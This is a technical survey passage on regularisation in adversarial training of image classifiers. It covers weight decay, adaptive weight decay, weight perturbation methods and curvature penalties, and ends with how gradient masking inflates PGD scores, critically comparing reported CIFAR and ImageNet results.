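The loss was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.6 on SVHN. It was 22.8 points on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training a published model at a budget of 4/255. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks removed the effect, although larger networks did better both at their best and at the end of training.

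All of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 runs used weight decay of 0.0005, a common default, so decay at the usual strength does not prevent robust overfitting. Xiao and colleagues, who mostly used the same value, trained a VGG-19 (an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections) that had an error rate of 0.02% on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but 58.92% on attacked test images.

Early stopping is the simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the checkpoint (saved version of the network) that did best. With an 18-layer ResNet, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images. Choosing the checkpoint using the test images, which is a form of cheating, gave 53.3%. Early stopping alone matched the gains that most newer training methods had claimed over plain PGD training.

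### Turning up the penalty

If the usual decay is too weak to stop robust overfitting, a stronger penalty might do better. Rice and colleagues tried six L2 strengths, between 0.0005 and 5, and four L1 strengths, between 0.000005 and 0.005. The table gives the best result of each search on the 18-layer ResNet, converted from error rates to accuracies. The attack is again 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
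|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) | 81.8% |
| L1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.6% |
| L2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 85.1% |

The paper gives two figures for the final error with an L2 penalty. The main text and one table give 55.2% (44.8% accuracy), while a more detailed table gives 51.4%. The detailed table also lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which fits only 55.2%. But Rice and colleagues call L2 the best of the explicit penalties, which is true only if the error is 51.4%, since L1 ended at 53.0%. They also give the best λ as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another. None of this changes the conclusion, because a network trained to the end with an L2 penalty was at least 4.5 points worse than one that stopped early.

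No penalty strength in either search solved the problem. With the weaker penalties, robust accuracy still peaked and then fell. The strongest penalties removed the fall, but only because the network could no longer fit the training images, which left its accuracy equally poor on training and test images.

The first column of the table shows what a penalty adds to early stopping. The best L2 checkpoint beat the best ordinary one by 0.3 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. Rice and colleagues picked both checkpoints on the test set, and the L2 result is also the best of several strengths, so a difference this small is not evidence that the penalty helps. The L1 penalty made the best checkpoint worse.

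Adjusting the learning rate helped more. Dropping it to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of 0.01, raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%, though this too is a small difference between single runs. Weight decay and the learning rate have partly the same effect in layers with batch normalisation, so a search over λ would probably find some of the same improvement.

At nearly equal robust accuracy, the L2 checkpoint classified 85.1% of unaltered images correctly, against 81.8% for early stopping alone. Part of this gap may be chance, because clean accuracy can differ between neighbouring checkpoints. If the gap is real, the benefit of adding a stronger penalty to early stopping is higher accuracy on unaltered images.

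The baseline in this experiment already includes weight decay. The weakest L2 penalty tested was the usual 0.0005, and the L1 runs apparently had that much L2 decay as well. The sweep therefore shows that more decay adds little robust accuracy to early stopping, but it can't show what would happen without any decay.

Xiao and colleagues also tested increasingly large penalties on VGG networks trained with 20-step PGD. A penalty of 0.0005 gave the best robust accuracy. Larger values reduced the weight norms and narrowed the gap between training and test performance, as the norm-based bounds predict, but worsened the fit to the training images. At 0.01, training failed completely.

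Rice and colleagues' ResNet, by contrast, still trained and still overfitted at that strength, so a λ that is safe for one network can be useless for another. Both groups started SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, so the learning rate does not explain the difference. It may come from the architecture or from how each group's code applies the penalty. Rice and colleagues did not apply it to biases or batch-normalisation parameters.

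### Tuned decay against the customary value

Ghiasi and colleagues searched the range more finely, training a Wide ResNet against PGD-7 at each of 17 values of λ from 0.00005 to 0.005, each about a third larger than the one before. They chose both the checkpoint and λ using a 3-step PGD attack on a held-out 10% of the training images, so every result already includes early stopping.

The clearest comparison between a default and a tuned penalty comes from their CIFAR-100 runs with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

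| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default, λ = 0.0005 | 58.09% | 22.55% |
| Tuned, λ = 0.00281 | 62.24% | 26.38% |

Tuning weight decay alone raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.2. The default is not always too small, however. With ordinary SGD and 200 epochs on the same dataset, the search selected the default of 0.0005. It selected 0.00281 at 100 epochs and 0.00028 at 300 epochs, a tenfold difference. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best of the fixed values reported was 0.000005.

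This sensitivity can spoil comparisons between defences. Ghiasi and colleagues list published CIFAR-100 results for plain adversarial training and seven alternatives, all on a slightly deeper Wide ResNet. Plain adversarial training scored 24.76% under AutoAttack and the best alternative scored 25.30%, a difference of about a seventh of the gain from tuning λ in the table above. If a new method and its baseline use different decay, or if only the new method's decay was tuned, a lead of half a point is not evidence that the method is better. A fair comparison requires tuning λ separately for each, with equal effort.

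Despite this, practice seems to have changed little. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 in 2020, and Xiao and colleagues still used it as their main setting in 2026.

### Letting the penalty follow the gradient

Even the best fixed λ left Ghiasi and colleagues with some robust overfitting. At 0.00089, their best value for CIFAR-10, the loss on attacked validation images still rose late in training. Larger values prevented the rise but held back the fit. They concluded that no single strength suited the whole run, and proposed adaptive weight decay, which recalculates λ at every step t:

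$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|\nabla w_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Here ∇wₜ is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, excluding the penalty, and λ_awd is a constant the trainer chooses. The penalty's gradient has length λₜ‖wₜ‖, so the rule keeps it at a fixed fraction of the loss gradient's length, which is 2.2% when λ_awd = 0.022.

Suppose the weights have norm 10 and the gradient has norm 0.5. Then λₜ is 0.022 × 0.5/10 = 0.0011. If the gradient shrinks to 0.1, λₜ falls to 0.00022, and the penalty weakens along with the loss. If instead the weights shrink to 5 while the gradient stays at 0.5, λₜ doubles to 0.0022. The algorithm averages λₜ with earlier values, with the newest counting for 90%, and then takes an ordinary decay step. The extra computation is negligible.

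Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best network trained with adaptive weight decay to the best one trained with fixed weight decay on six datasets. They tried 17 values for fixed decay and only 9 for adaptive decay, and used early stopping with both. These are the results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Fixed decay | Adaptive decay | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 4.84 |
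| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 4.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% | 3.01 |
| SVHN | 44.16% | 47.10% | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 78.73% | 79.24% | 0.51 |
| Flowers | 32.35% | 39.22% | 6.87 |

Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points. The Flowers result is the least certain, because the best fixed λ was 0.005, the top of the range, and a larger value might have done better. An 18-layer ResNet gained 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100, so the improvement does not depend on the Wide ResNet.

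Adaptive weight decay does improve robustness beyond what early stopping achieves, by an amount that depends on the attack and the length of training. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of epochs, retuning the fixed penalty each time but keeping the same adaptive setting throughout. The table shows robust accuracy for fixed and then adaptive decay, with the gain in brackets.

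| Dataset and epochs | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 52.5% → 54.1% (1.6) | 48.0% → 49.5% (1.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 50.6% → 54.9% (4.3) | 46.6% → 51.2% (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 50.0% → 54.0% (4.0) | 45.7% → 50.0% (4.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 48.6% → 52.7% (4.1) | 44.5% → 48.8% (4.3) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 29.6% → 32.3% (2.7) | 25.1% → 26.4% (1.3) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 28.1% → 33.2% (5.1) | 23.4% → 26.7% (3.3) |
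| CIFAR-100, 200 | 25.1% → 32.9% (7.8) | 22.2% → 26.4% (4.2) |

(For CIFAR-100 at 300 epochs, the adaptive results are identical to those at 200 epochs in every column. That looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

On CIFAR-10, the gain is nearly the same under PGD and AutoAttack, although every network is less accurate under AutoAttack. The gains differ more on CIFAR-100, where at 200 epochs the gain is 7.8 points under PGD and 4.2 under AutoAttack, so a paper that used PGD alone would have reported almost twice the improvement. More PGD steps would not have corrected this, since going from 20 steps to 100 changed these scores by 0.2 points at most.

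Fixed decay also does best with the shortest training in these rows. Its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 falls from 48.0% at 50 epochs to 44.5% at 300, even with early stopping. When each method gets its best training length, the gain is 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 (48.0% to 51.2%) instead of 4.84, and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 (25.1% to 26.7%). So some of the headline gain comes from training the fixed-decay networks for too long.

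Chance variation between runs is large enough to matter here. Ghiasi and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 0.00158 twice, apparently with identical settings, with AutoAttack scores of 44.7% and 45.7%. A gain of 4 points is well above that difference, and it recurs across datasets and architectures. The gains of about 1.5 points at 50 epochs are much less certain.

### Why a varying penalty might work

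Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the gain to a better balance between fitting the images and keeping the weights small. On CIFAR-10, the norm of all the weights was 7.11 with adaptive decay and 35.58 with fixed decay. The adaptive network also scored lower on the objective that fixed decay is meant to minimise, with a total of 0.08 against 0.58. That difference comes from the penalty term, which is ½ × 0.00089 × 35.58² = 0.56 for the fixed network and 0.02 for the adaptive one. The weights in normalised layers can shrink without changing any prediction, so the lower total is weak evidence of a better solution.

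The effective learning rate offers another explanation. In a normalised layer, once the growth from gradient steps (η²‖g‖² in squared norm, with g for the loss gradient) balances the shrinkage from decay (about 2ηλ‖w‖²), each step turns the weights through an angle of roughly η‖g‖/‖w‖ radians. This works out as

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}\ \text{ with fixed decay,}\qquad 2\lambda_{\text{awd}}\ \text{ with adaptive decay.}$$

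With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00089, the fixed rule gives an angle of 0.013, which shrinks as the learning rate falls. The adaptive rule with λ_awd = 0.022 gives 0.044 at any learning rate. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores the momentum used in the real runs, but it suggests that adaptive decay keeps the weights moving late in training, when a network with fixed decay settles and begins to memorise the attacked images.

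Another of Ghiasi and colleagues' findings fits this account. In CIFAR-100 training without attacks, they raised the learning rate to 1.0, ten times their usual value. Networks with fixed decay reached only 7.9% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for those with adaptive decay. Zhang and colleagues' norm-copying control would help separate the two explanations.

The overall strength of the penalty appears to matter more than how it is distributed among the weights. AdaDecay, an earlier method, gives each weight its own multiplier between 0 and 2, but the multipliers average 1, so the overall strength stays the same. In Ghiasi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, AdaDecay reached 24.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.53% for fixed decay and 27.15% for their own method.

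Adaptive decay helps little when a network is not overfitting. On ImageNet, Ghiasi and colleagues used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 underfits its training images in this setting. The best fixed penalty gave 26.71% robust accuracy and the best adaptive one gave 26.84%.

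## Do other regularisers do better than an L2 penalty?

Some other regularisers beat both an L2 penalty and early stopping under PGD, although not all of these gains hold under other attacks. These regularisers constrain properties that affect predictions, such as how steeply the loss rises when the weights or pixels change. By contrast, in a layer with batch normalisation, a network can reduce an L2 penalty by shrinking its weights without changing its predictions.

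### Perturbing the weights as well as the image

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. It applies the min-max idea twice, to the images and to the weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i,\,w+v),\,y_i\big)$$

Here v is a temporary change to the weights. In each layer l its length may be at most γ times the length of that layer's weights, and γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01. For each batch, the trainer

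1. runs PGD on the images against the current weights,
2. computes the gradient of the attacked loss with respect to the weights and moves them by v in the direction that raises the loss,
3. computes the gradient again at the moved weights w + v,
4. takes v away and applies the gradient from step 3 to the original weights.

With ten PGD steps and one weight step, this costs twelve forward and backward passes per batch instead of eleven.

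When γ is small, the worst v adds roughly this much to the loss:

$$\gamma\sum_l \|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_{w_l}L\|$$

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) penalises weights around which the loss is steep. Rescaling the weights in a normalised layer can't reduce this penalty, because it depends on the size of the weights multiplied by the size of the gradient. If the weights halve, the gradient doubles and the product stays the same.

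Wu, Xia and Wang were motivated to develop AWP by a pattern they saw when they plotted the loss on attacked images around the trained weights at different epochs. The loss became steeper whenever the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened, and this happened with several learning-rate schedules, architectures and datasets. They compared AWP with weight penalties on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet and the penalty strengths that had done best in Rice and colleagues' search. The figures are averages over five runs, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

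| Training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 52.8% | 44.4% | 85.6% |
| With stronger L2 penalty | 51.6% | 47.4% | 81.1% |
| With L1 penalty | 52.0% | 48.8% | 82.8% |
| With AWP | 55.4% | 54.7% | 82.0% |

AWP almost eliminated robust overfitting. It also gained 2.6 points over the best checkpoint of plain training, whereas the L2 penalty lost 1.2. However, AWP lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

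The benefit persists under AutoAttack. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, report results for AWP combined with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits the model to unaltered images and penalises differences between its predictions for each image and the attacked copy. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7% for an 18-layer ResNet and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100, it raised the Wide ResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 26.9% to 28.5%. Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in each case.

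These comparisons don't show how much AWP would add to well-tuned weight decay, since the standard recipe here uses the customary value of 0.0005. Ghiasi and colleagues tuned the decay with ASAM, an optimiser that, like AWP, looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Tuning still added 3.8 points under AutoAttack, about as much as AWP adds to TRADES. The gains from AWP and from tuning the decay may overlap or add up.

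### Perturbing the weights only where the loss is low

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, varied the size of the weight perturbation, γ, over a wide range and found that small values improved the best robust accuracy while large ones reduced it. Their explanation is that resisting large changes to its weights uses up some of a network's limited capacity, leaving less for resisting changes to the image.

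They then sorted the attacked training images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from only the low-loss or only the high-loss images. The low-loss images were enough to stop robust overfitting, while the high-loss images did not stop it and made the network less robust. This fits the idea that robust overfitting comes from memorising attacked images that the network already handles well.

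Their refinement, robust weight perturbation (RWP), therefore ignores images whose loss is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, equivalent to a probability of 0.18 for the correct label. Early in training, most attacked images have losses above it and the method leaves the weights unperturbed. Later, it perturbs the weights in up to ten steps, stopping once the loss on every image in the batch exceeds the threshold. In the worst case, this nearly doubles the computation needed for training with 10-step PGD.

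Yu and colleagues report these results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint, with weight decay of 0.0005 throughout. The last column shows results under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, which targets the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 86.5% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
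| With AWP | 85.7% | 58.6% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| With RWP | 86.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 56.6% |

RWP improves on AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by 0.8 under the other loss. The table gives reason to doubt Yu and colleagues' claim that the gains across attacks are evidence against gradient masking. The difference between the two kinds of attack is one point for plain training and more than six for RWP, and extra PGD steps do not narrow it. Yu and colleagues also chose the threshold of 1.7 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on test images, which could favour settings that suit PGD.

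RWP may still be a real improvement. Combined with TRADES, it beat AWP by 1.3 points under PGD and by 2.2 under the Carlini–Wagner loss, the attack on which it had looked worse before. A reasonable estimate is that RWP adds one or two points of robust accuracy over AWP, and about one point of clean accuracy.

### Limiting how far a layer stretches its input

An L2 penalty acts on the sum of a matrix's squared weights, which equals the sum of its squared singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions). The largest singular value, called the spectral norm and written σ here, matters most to an attacker because it is the most the matrix can stretch a perturbation. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 doesn't lengthen any perturbation, but one with a single singular value of 10 and the rest zero can make a perturbation ten times as long. An L2 penalty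 treats the two matrices alike because the squared singular values sum to 100 in both.

Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix so that its spectral norm stays at or below a chosen cap. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, a perturbation of L2 length ε can then move the logits by an L2 distance of at most ε times the product of the layers' caps. If every cap is 1 and ε is 0.5, the logits move by at most 0.5, and the gap between any two of them changes by at most 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If an image's top logit leads by more than that, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. However, the caps also make it harder for the network to produce such a lead.

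Farnia and colleagues combined this method with adversarial training and proved a bound on the robust generalisation gap that depends on spectral norms. Jin and colleagues restate that bound, along with a later version that removes an awkward extra factor. In the later version, the leading term is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,l^2h\log(lh)\;\prod_{j}\sigma_j^2\;\sum_j \|W_j\|_F^2/\sigma_j^2}{\mu^2\,n}}$$

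for l layers of width h, n training images and inputs of size at most B. The new quantity is μ, a margin. The bound counts a training image as an error unless its correct logit leads by more than μ under attack.

The bound that Xiao and colleagues proved for Frobenius norms falls when all the weights shrink, even though no prediction changes. Including the margin μ corrects this. If each layer of a four-layer ReLU network shrinks to 0.9 of its size, the product of the σ² falls to 0.43 of its old value. The logits fall to 0.656 of theirs, so μ must fall by the same factor for the same images to exceed it. μ² therefore also falls to 0.43 of its old value, and the bound stays the same. Lowering the bound requires a real change in the function, such as larger margins for the same product of the σ².

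Batch normalisation undermines the method as it does weight decay, because capping σ changes nothing in a normalised layer unless the cap also covers the normalisation's rescaling. Chen and colleagues found that weight decay in the Muon optimiser implicitly caps each layer's spectral norm, but this cap has the same problem in normalised layers.

### Reducing correlations between weights

Jin and colleagues start from a similar bound but treat the weights as random, as if noise had been added to the trained values. Earlier proofs assumed the noise in different weights was independent. Allowing it to be correlated adds terms to the bound, and these terms shrink as the correlations weaken. Their method, second-order statistics optimisation (S2O), adds a penalty meant to reduce these terms.

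For a layer with 1,000 units, the full correlation matrix would take several terabytes of memory, so Jin and colleagues approximate it from the curvature of the loss. This gives two much smaller matrices for each layer, and they keep only the one that comes from the layer's inputs. To compute it, they average aaᵀ over the batch, where a is the vector of those inputs, then invert the result and rescale it so that its diagonal entries are 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of this matrix, computed once for unaltered images and once for attacked ones, times a strength α.

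With only two inputs, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and some number r in the other two places, so the penalty is 2 + 2r². It is 2.72 when r is 0.6 and falls to its minimum of 2 when r is zero. In effect, S2O pushes the network towards features that don't duplicate one another. Jin and colleagues apply it only to the last layer, which keeps the extra training time to about 19% per epoch.

They tried several strengths on an 18-layer ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10.

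| α | Clean | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no S2O) | 82.4% | 62.3% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 62.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.4% | 60.3% | 54.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 58.4% | 52.9% | 46.7% |

The baseline seems to be an early checkpoint, since 52.8% is typical of the best checkpoint from plain training, and a fully trained network would score far above 62.3% on its training images. Weight decay was 0.0005.

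The setting that does best under PGD raises PGD accuracy by 2.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2. The largest AutoAttack gain at any setting is 1.4 points, not much more than the one-point difference between two apparently identical runs in Ghiasi and colleagues' experiments. At α = 0.3, PGD accuracy is 1.5 points above the baseline, but AutoAttack accuracy is 0.6 points below it.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless use that value as the default in most of their other experiments, where it does better. Added to TRADES, S2O raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 1.4 points on three combinations of network and dataset. Added to TRADES with AWP, it changed AutoAttack accuracy by +0.7, −0.3 and +1.4 points, while accuracy under PGD rose by 1.1 to 1.9 points every time. S2O probably has a small real benefit, clearly smaller than AWP's. It also usually raises clean accuracy, by as much as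 3.9 points for TRADES with AWP on CIFAR-100.

### Penalising the gradient at the image

A penalty can also act on the loss as a function of the image and ignore the weights altogether. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, proposed minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x L(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x L(x)\big]$$

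where Σ is a matrix that records how adversarial changes to different pixels go together. If Σ is the identity matrix, the second term is simply the squared length of the input gradient. They derived the penalty by asking how much the average loss would rise if random noise with this pattern were added to the images.

This regulariser takes little compute. The trainer computes the gradient with respect to the image in one backward pass, then differentiates that gradient with respect to the weights. Estimating Σ also requires some attacks, but not at every step once the estimate is good.

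Roth and colleagues call the penalty complementary to weight decay, because it acts near the training images and weight decay has its largest effect in regions without any. The penalty also depends only on the function the network computes, so a network with batch normalisation can't reduce it by shrinking weights. However, a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. For logistic regression, the squared gradient length is (1 − p)²‖w‖₂², where p is the probability of the correct label. In the earlier example, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 2, half the squared gradient length is 0.037. Doubling w reduces this to 0.003 without moving the boundary or any adversarial example. Gradients that vanish in this way can also leave an attack such as PGD without a useful gradient to follow, which can make the network look more robust than it is.

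It is also unclear how much such a penalty adds to adversarial training, which already makes the loss less steep around each image. Roth and colleagues tested their method as a replacement for adversarial training rather than in combination with it, and its advantage over simpler penalties was largest against a smooth noise attack they had designed themselves. Adversarial training with few attack steps can miss the curvature of the loss, meaning how its slope changes as the image moves away from the original.

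### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Training with FGSM needs two passes per batch, compared with eleven for 10-step PGD, but it often works for several epochs and then fails abruptly. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from a random start, at a large budget of 16/255. Training collapsed at the 13th epoch. By the end, the network classified 76.6% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD examples. Clean accuracy had risen to 80.8%, from 54.7% at the best checkpoint, so the failure was visible only in the PGD accuracy.

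The reason is that FGSM checks the loss at only one place, a full step from where it starts. Let t be the fraction of the budget used in the FGSM direction, and suppose the loss along that line is

$$L(t)=0.1+8t(1-t)$$

The loss is 0.1 at both the original image (t = 0) and the FGSM example (t = 1), so training on FGSM examples has nothing to correct. Halfway between them the loss is 2.1, and PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches that point in two steps. Training can therefore lower the training loss by making the loss surface more curved, without making the network robust.

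Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, measured this bending during training. Under FGSM training the curvature jumped at the moment PGD accuracy collapsed, whereas under PGD training it stayed low. They added a penalty on it:

$$\min_\theta\; L(x+\varepsilon g)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+\varepsilon g)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2,\qquad g=\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

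In the example, the slope is +8 at the start and −8 at the end, a difference of 16. If the loss were a straight line, the difference would be zero and FGSM would find the worst case in that direction.

Their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| FGSM with curvature penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
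| 20-step PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |

The penalty makes a useless defence resist PGD. The claim that it outperforms PGD training is much weaker, because the PGD-trained baseline scored only 44.4%, whereas Jin and colleagues' PGD-trained network of similar size reached 52.8% against an attack with the same number of steps.

The time saved also depends on which attack the penalty is compared with. Fifty epochs took 106 minutes with the penalty and 214 with 20-step PGD. Judging by the number of passes, 10-step PGD, which people usually train with, would have taken about 112 minutes, so the penalty would save little time over it. The penalty needs three passes, but they are slow because the trainer has to differentiate through gradients.

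Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, targets the same bending. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point u away from it, inside the budget, and penalises the angle between them:

$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+u)\big)\big)$$

The gradient alignment penalty is λ when the two gradients are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The curvature penalty halves when both gradients halve, so a network can reduce it by flattening the loss everywhere, including through overconfidence. Shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce the gradient alignment penalty, but that penalty doesn't always prevent the collapse, and all three runs with it collapsed in Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255.

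Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse by analogy with backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network output a particular label. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network learns to use it. That would account for the first row of Huang and colleagues' table, where the network does better on FGSM examples than on unaltered images. As a test, Zhao and colleagues added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class, and the collapse didn't happen.

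They also noticed that collapsed networks contain outliers, individual weights far larger than is typical for their layer. Their remedy is a weight penalty aimed only at these:

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+c}-10\Big)\,|w-\bar w_l|$$

Here W_l is the set of weights in convolutional layer l, w̄_l is their mean absolute value and c is a tiny constant. If w̄_l is 0.01, a weight of 0.02 deviates from it by 0.01, and the exponential multiplies this deviation by e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. A weight of 0.15 deviates by 0.14, and the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55. The penalty therefore barely restricts ordinary weights but strongly discourages outliers.

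The table shows results at 16/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD, so it represents the result of early stopping. FGSM-MEP is a stronger form of single-step training that starts each attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs.

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | Best | 54.7% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
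| | Final | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| With gradient alignment | Best | 58.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| | Final | 70.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, random start, with outlier penalty | Best | 74.3% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| | Final | 74.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% |
| FGSM-MEP | Best | 59.0% | 20.1% | 12.4% |
| | Final | 82.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| FGSM-MEP with outlier penalty | Best | 65.3% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| | Final | 65.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% |

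The outlier penalty kept training stable in all three runs of each kind. Compared with the early-stopped baseline, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1 points for FGSM with a random start and by 10.1 points for FGSM-MEP, and it also raised clean accuracy. Early stopping alone keeps a network from before the collapse, when it has had little time to learn. Gradient alignment with early stopping was slightly more robust than the outlier penalty on plain FGSM, but its clean accuracy was 16 points lower.

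Zhao and colleagues then replaced their penalty with an ordinary L2 penalty. On average over three runs, the network lost its robustness late in training, much as it had without any remedy. Clipping the outliers to a maximum size worked better, but training was unstable and the network could still lose its robustness.

They do not report the strength of the L2 penalty, so a search over λ might have found a value that delays the collapse. But there is reason to doubt that any value of λ would prevent it, because an L2 penalty shrinks all weights by the same proportion at each step. A weight that is 15 times its layer's average stays 15 times the average, and in a layer with batch normalisation only these ratios affect the output.

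## When does a regulariser raise the PGD score without making the model more robust?

A regulariser can raise accuracy under PGD either by leaving the network with fewer adversarial examples or by making PGD worse at finding the ones that exist, which is called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues note that masking can defeat gradient-based attacks without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations. An attacker who knows about the defence can often recover useful gradients by using a different loss or by estimating them from the network's outputs on many queries.

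### How PGD fails

At each step, PGD uses only the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel, which shows whether the loss rises or falls as that pixel's value increases. If the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and the pixel doesn't move. If this happens at every pixel, the attack stays at its starting point and the PGD score measures little more than clean accuracy.

Gradients can also be too noisy to follow. Let t run from 0 to 1 along a line from the original image to the edge of the budget, and suppose the loss along it is

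$$L(t)=t+0.1\sin(100t)$$

The loss rises by about 1 along the line, with a ripple of height 0.1 on top. The slope of the loss is 1 + 10 cos(100t), which is negative at about 47% of the points. An attack that follows the sign of the slope goes the wrong way at those points, even though the ripple barely affects how high the loss can get.

Finally, PGD may follow the gradient to a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with 100,000 restarts, and their results suggested that this seldom matters for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a regulariser can change the loss surface.

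### Large logits and zero gradients

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the correct logit in a two-class network leads by 5, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e⁵), about 0.0067, so the gradient is −0.0067 for the correct logit and +0.0067 for the wrong one. An attacker using these gradients to increase the loss tries to lower the correct logit and raise the wrong one.

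Multiplying both logits by a positive constant does not change the prediction for any image, so the network has the same adversarial examples. But the gradients change, because computers usually store them as 32-bit numbers.

| Logits multiplied by | Lead of correct logit | Probability of wrong class | Gradients in 32-bit arithmetic (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067, +0.0067 |
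| 10 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0, +1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0, 0 |

In the second row, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, and the loss gradient with respect to the correct logit becomes zero. This happens once the lead exceeds about 17. A sign-based attack still has a direction, because the sign does not depend on the gradient's size. But the attack now aims only to raise the wrong logit, without also lowering the correct one, which can be a worse direction.

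In the last row both gradients are zero, so the attack can't move. The smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the smallest positive one at any precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The wrong-class gradient therefore becomes zero at a lead of between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats numbers between those two limits.

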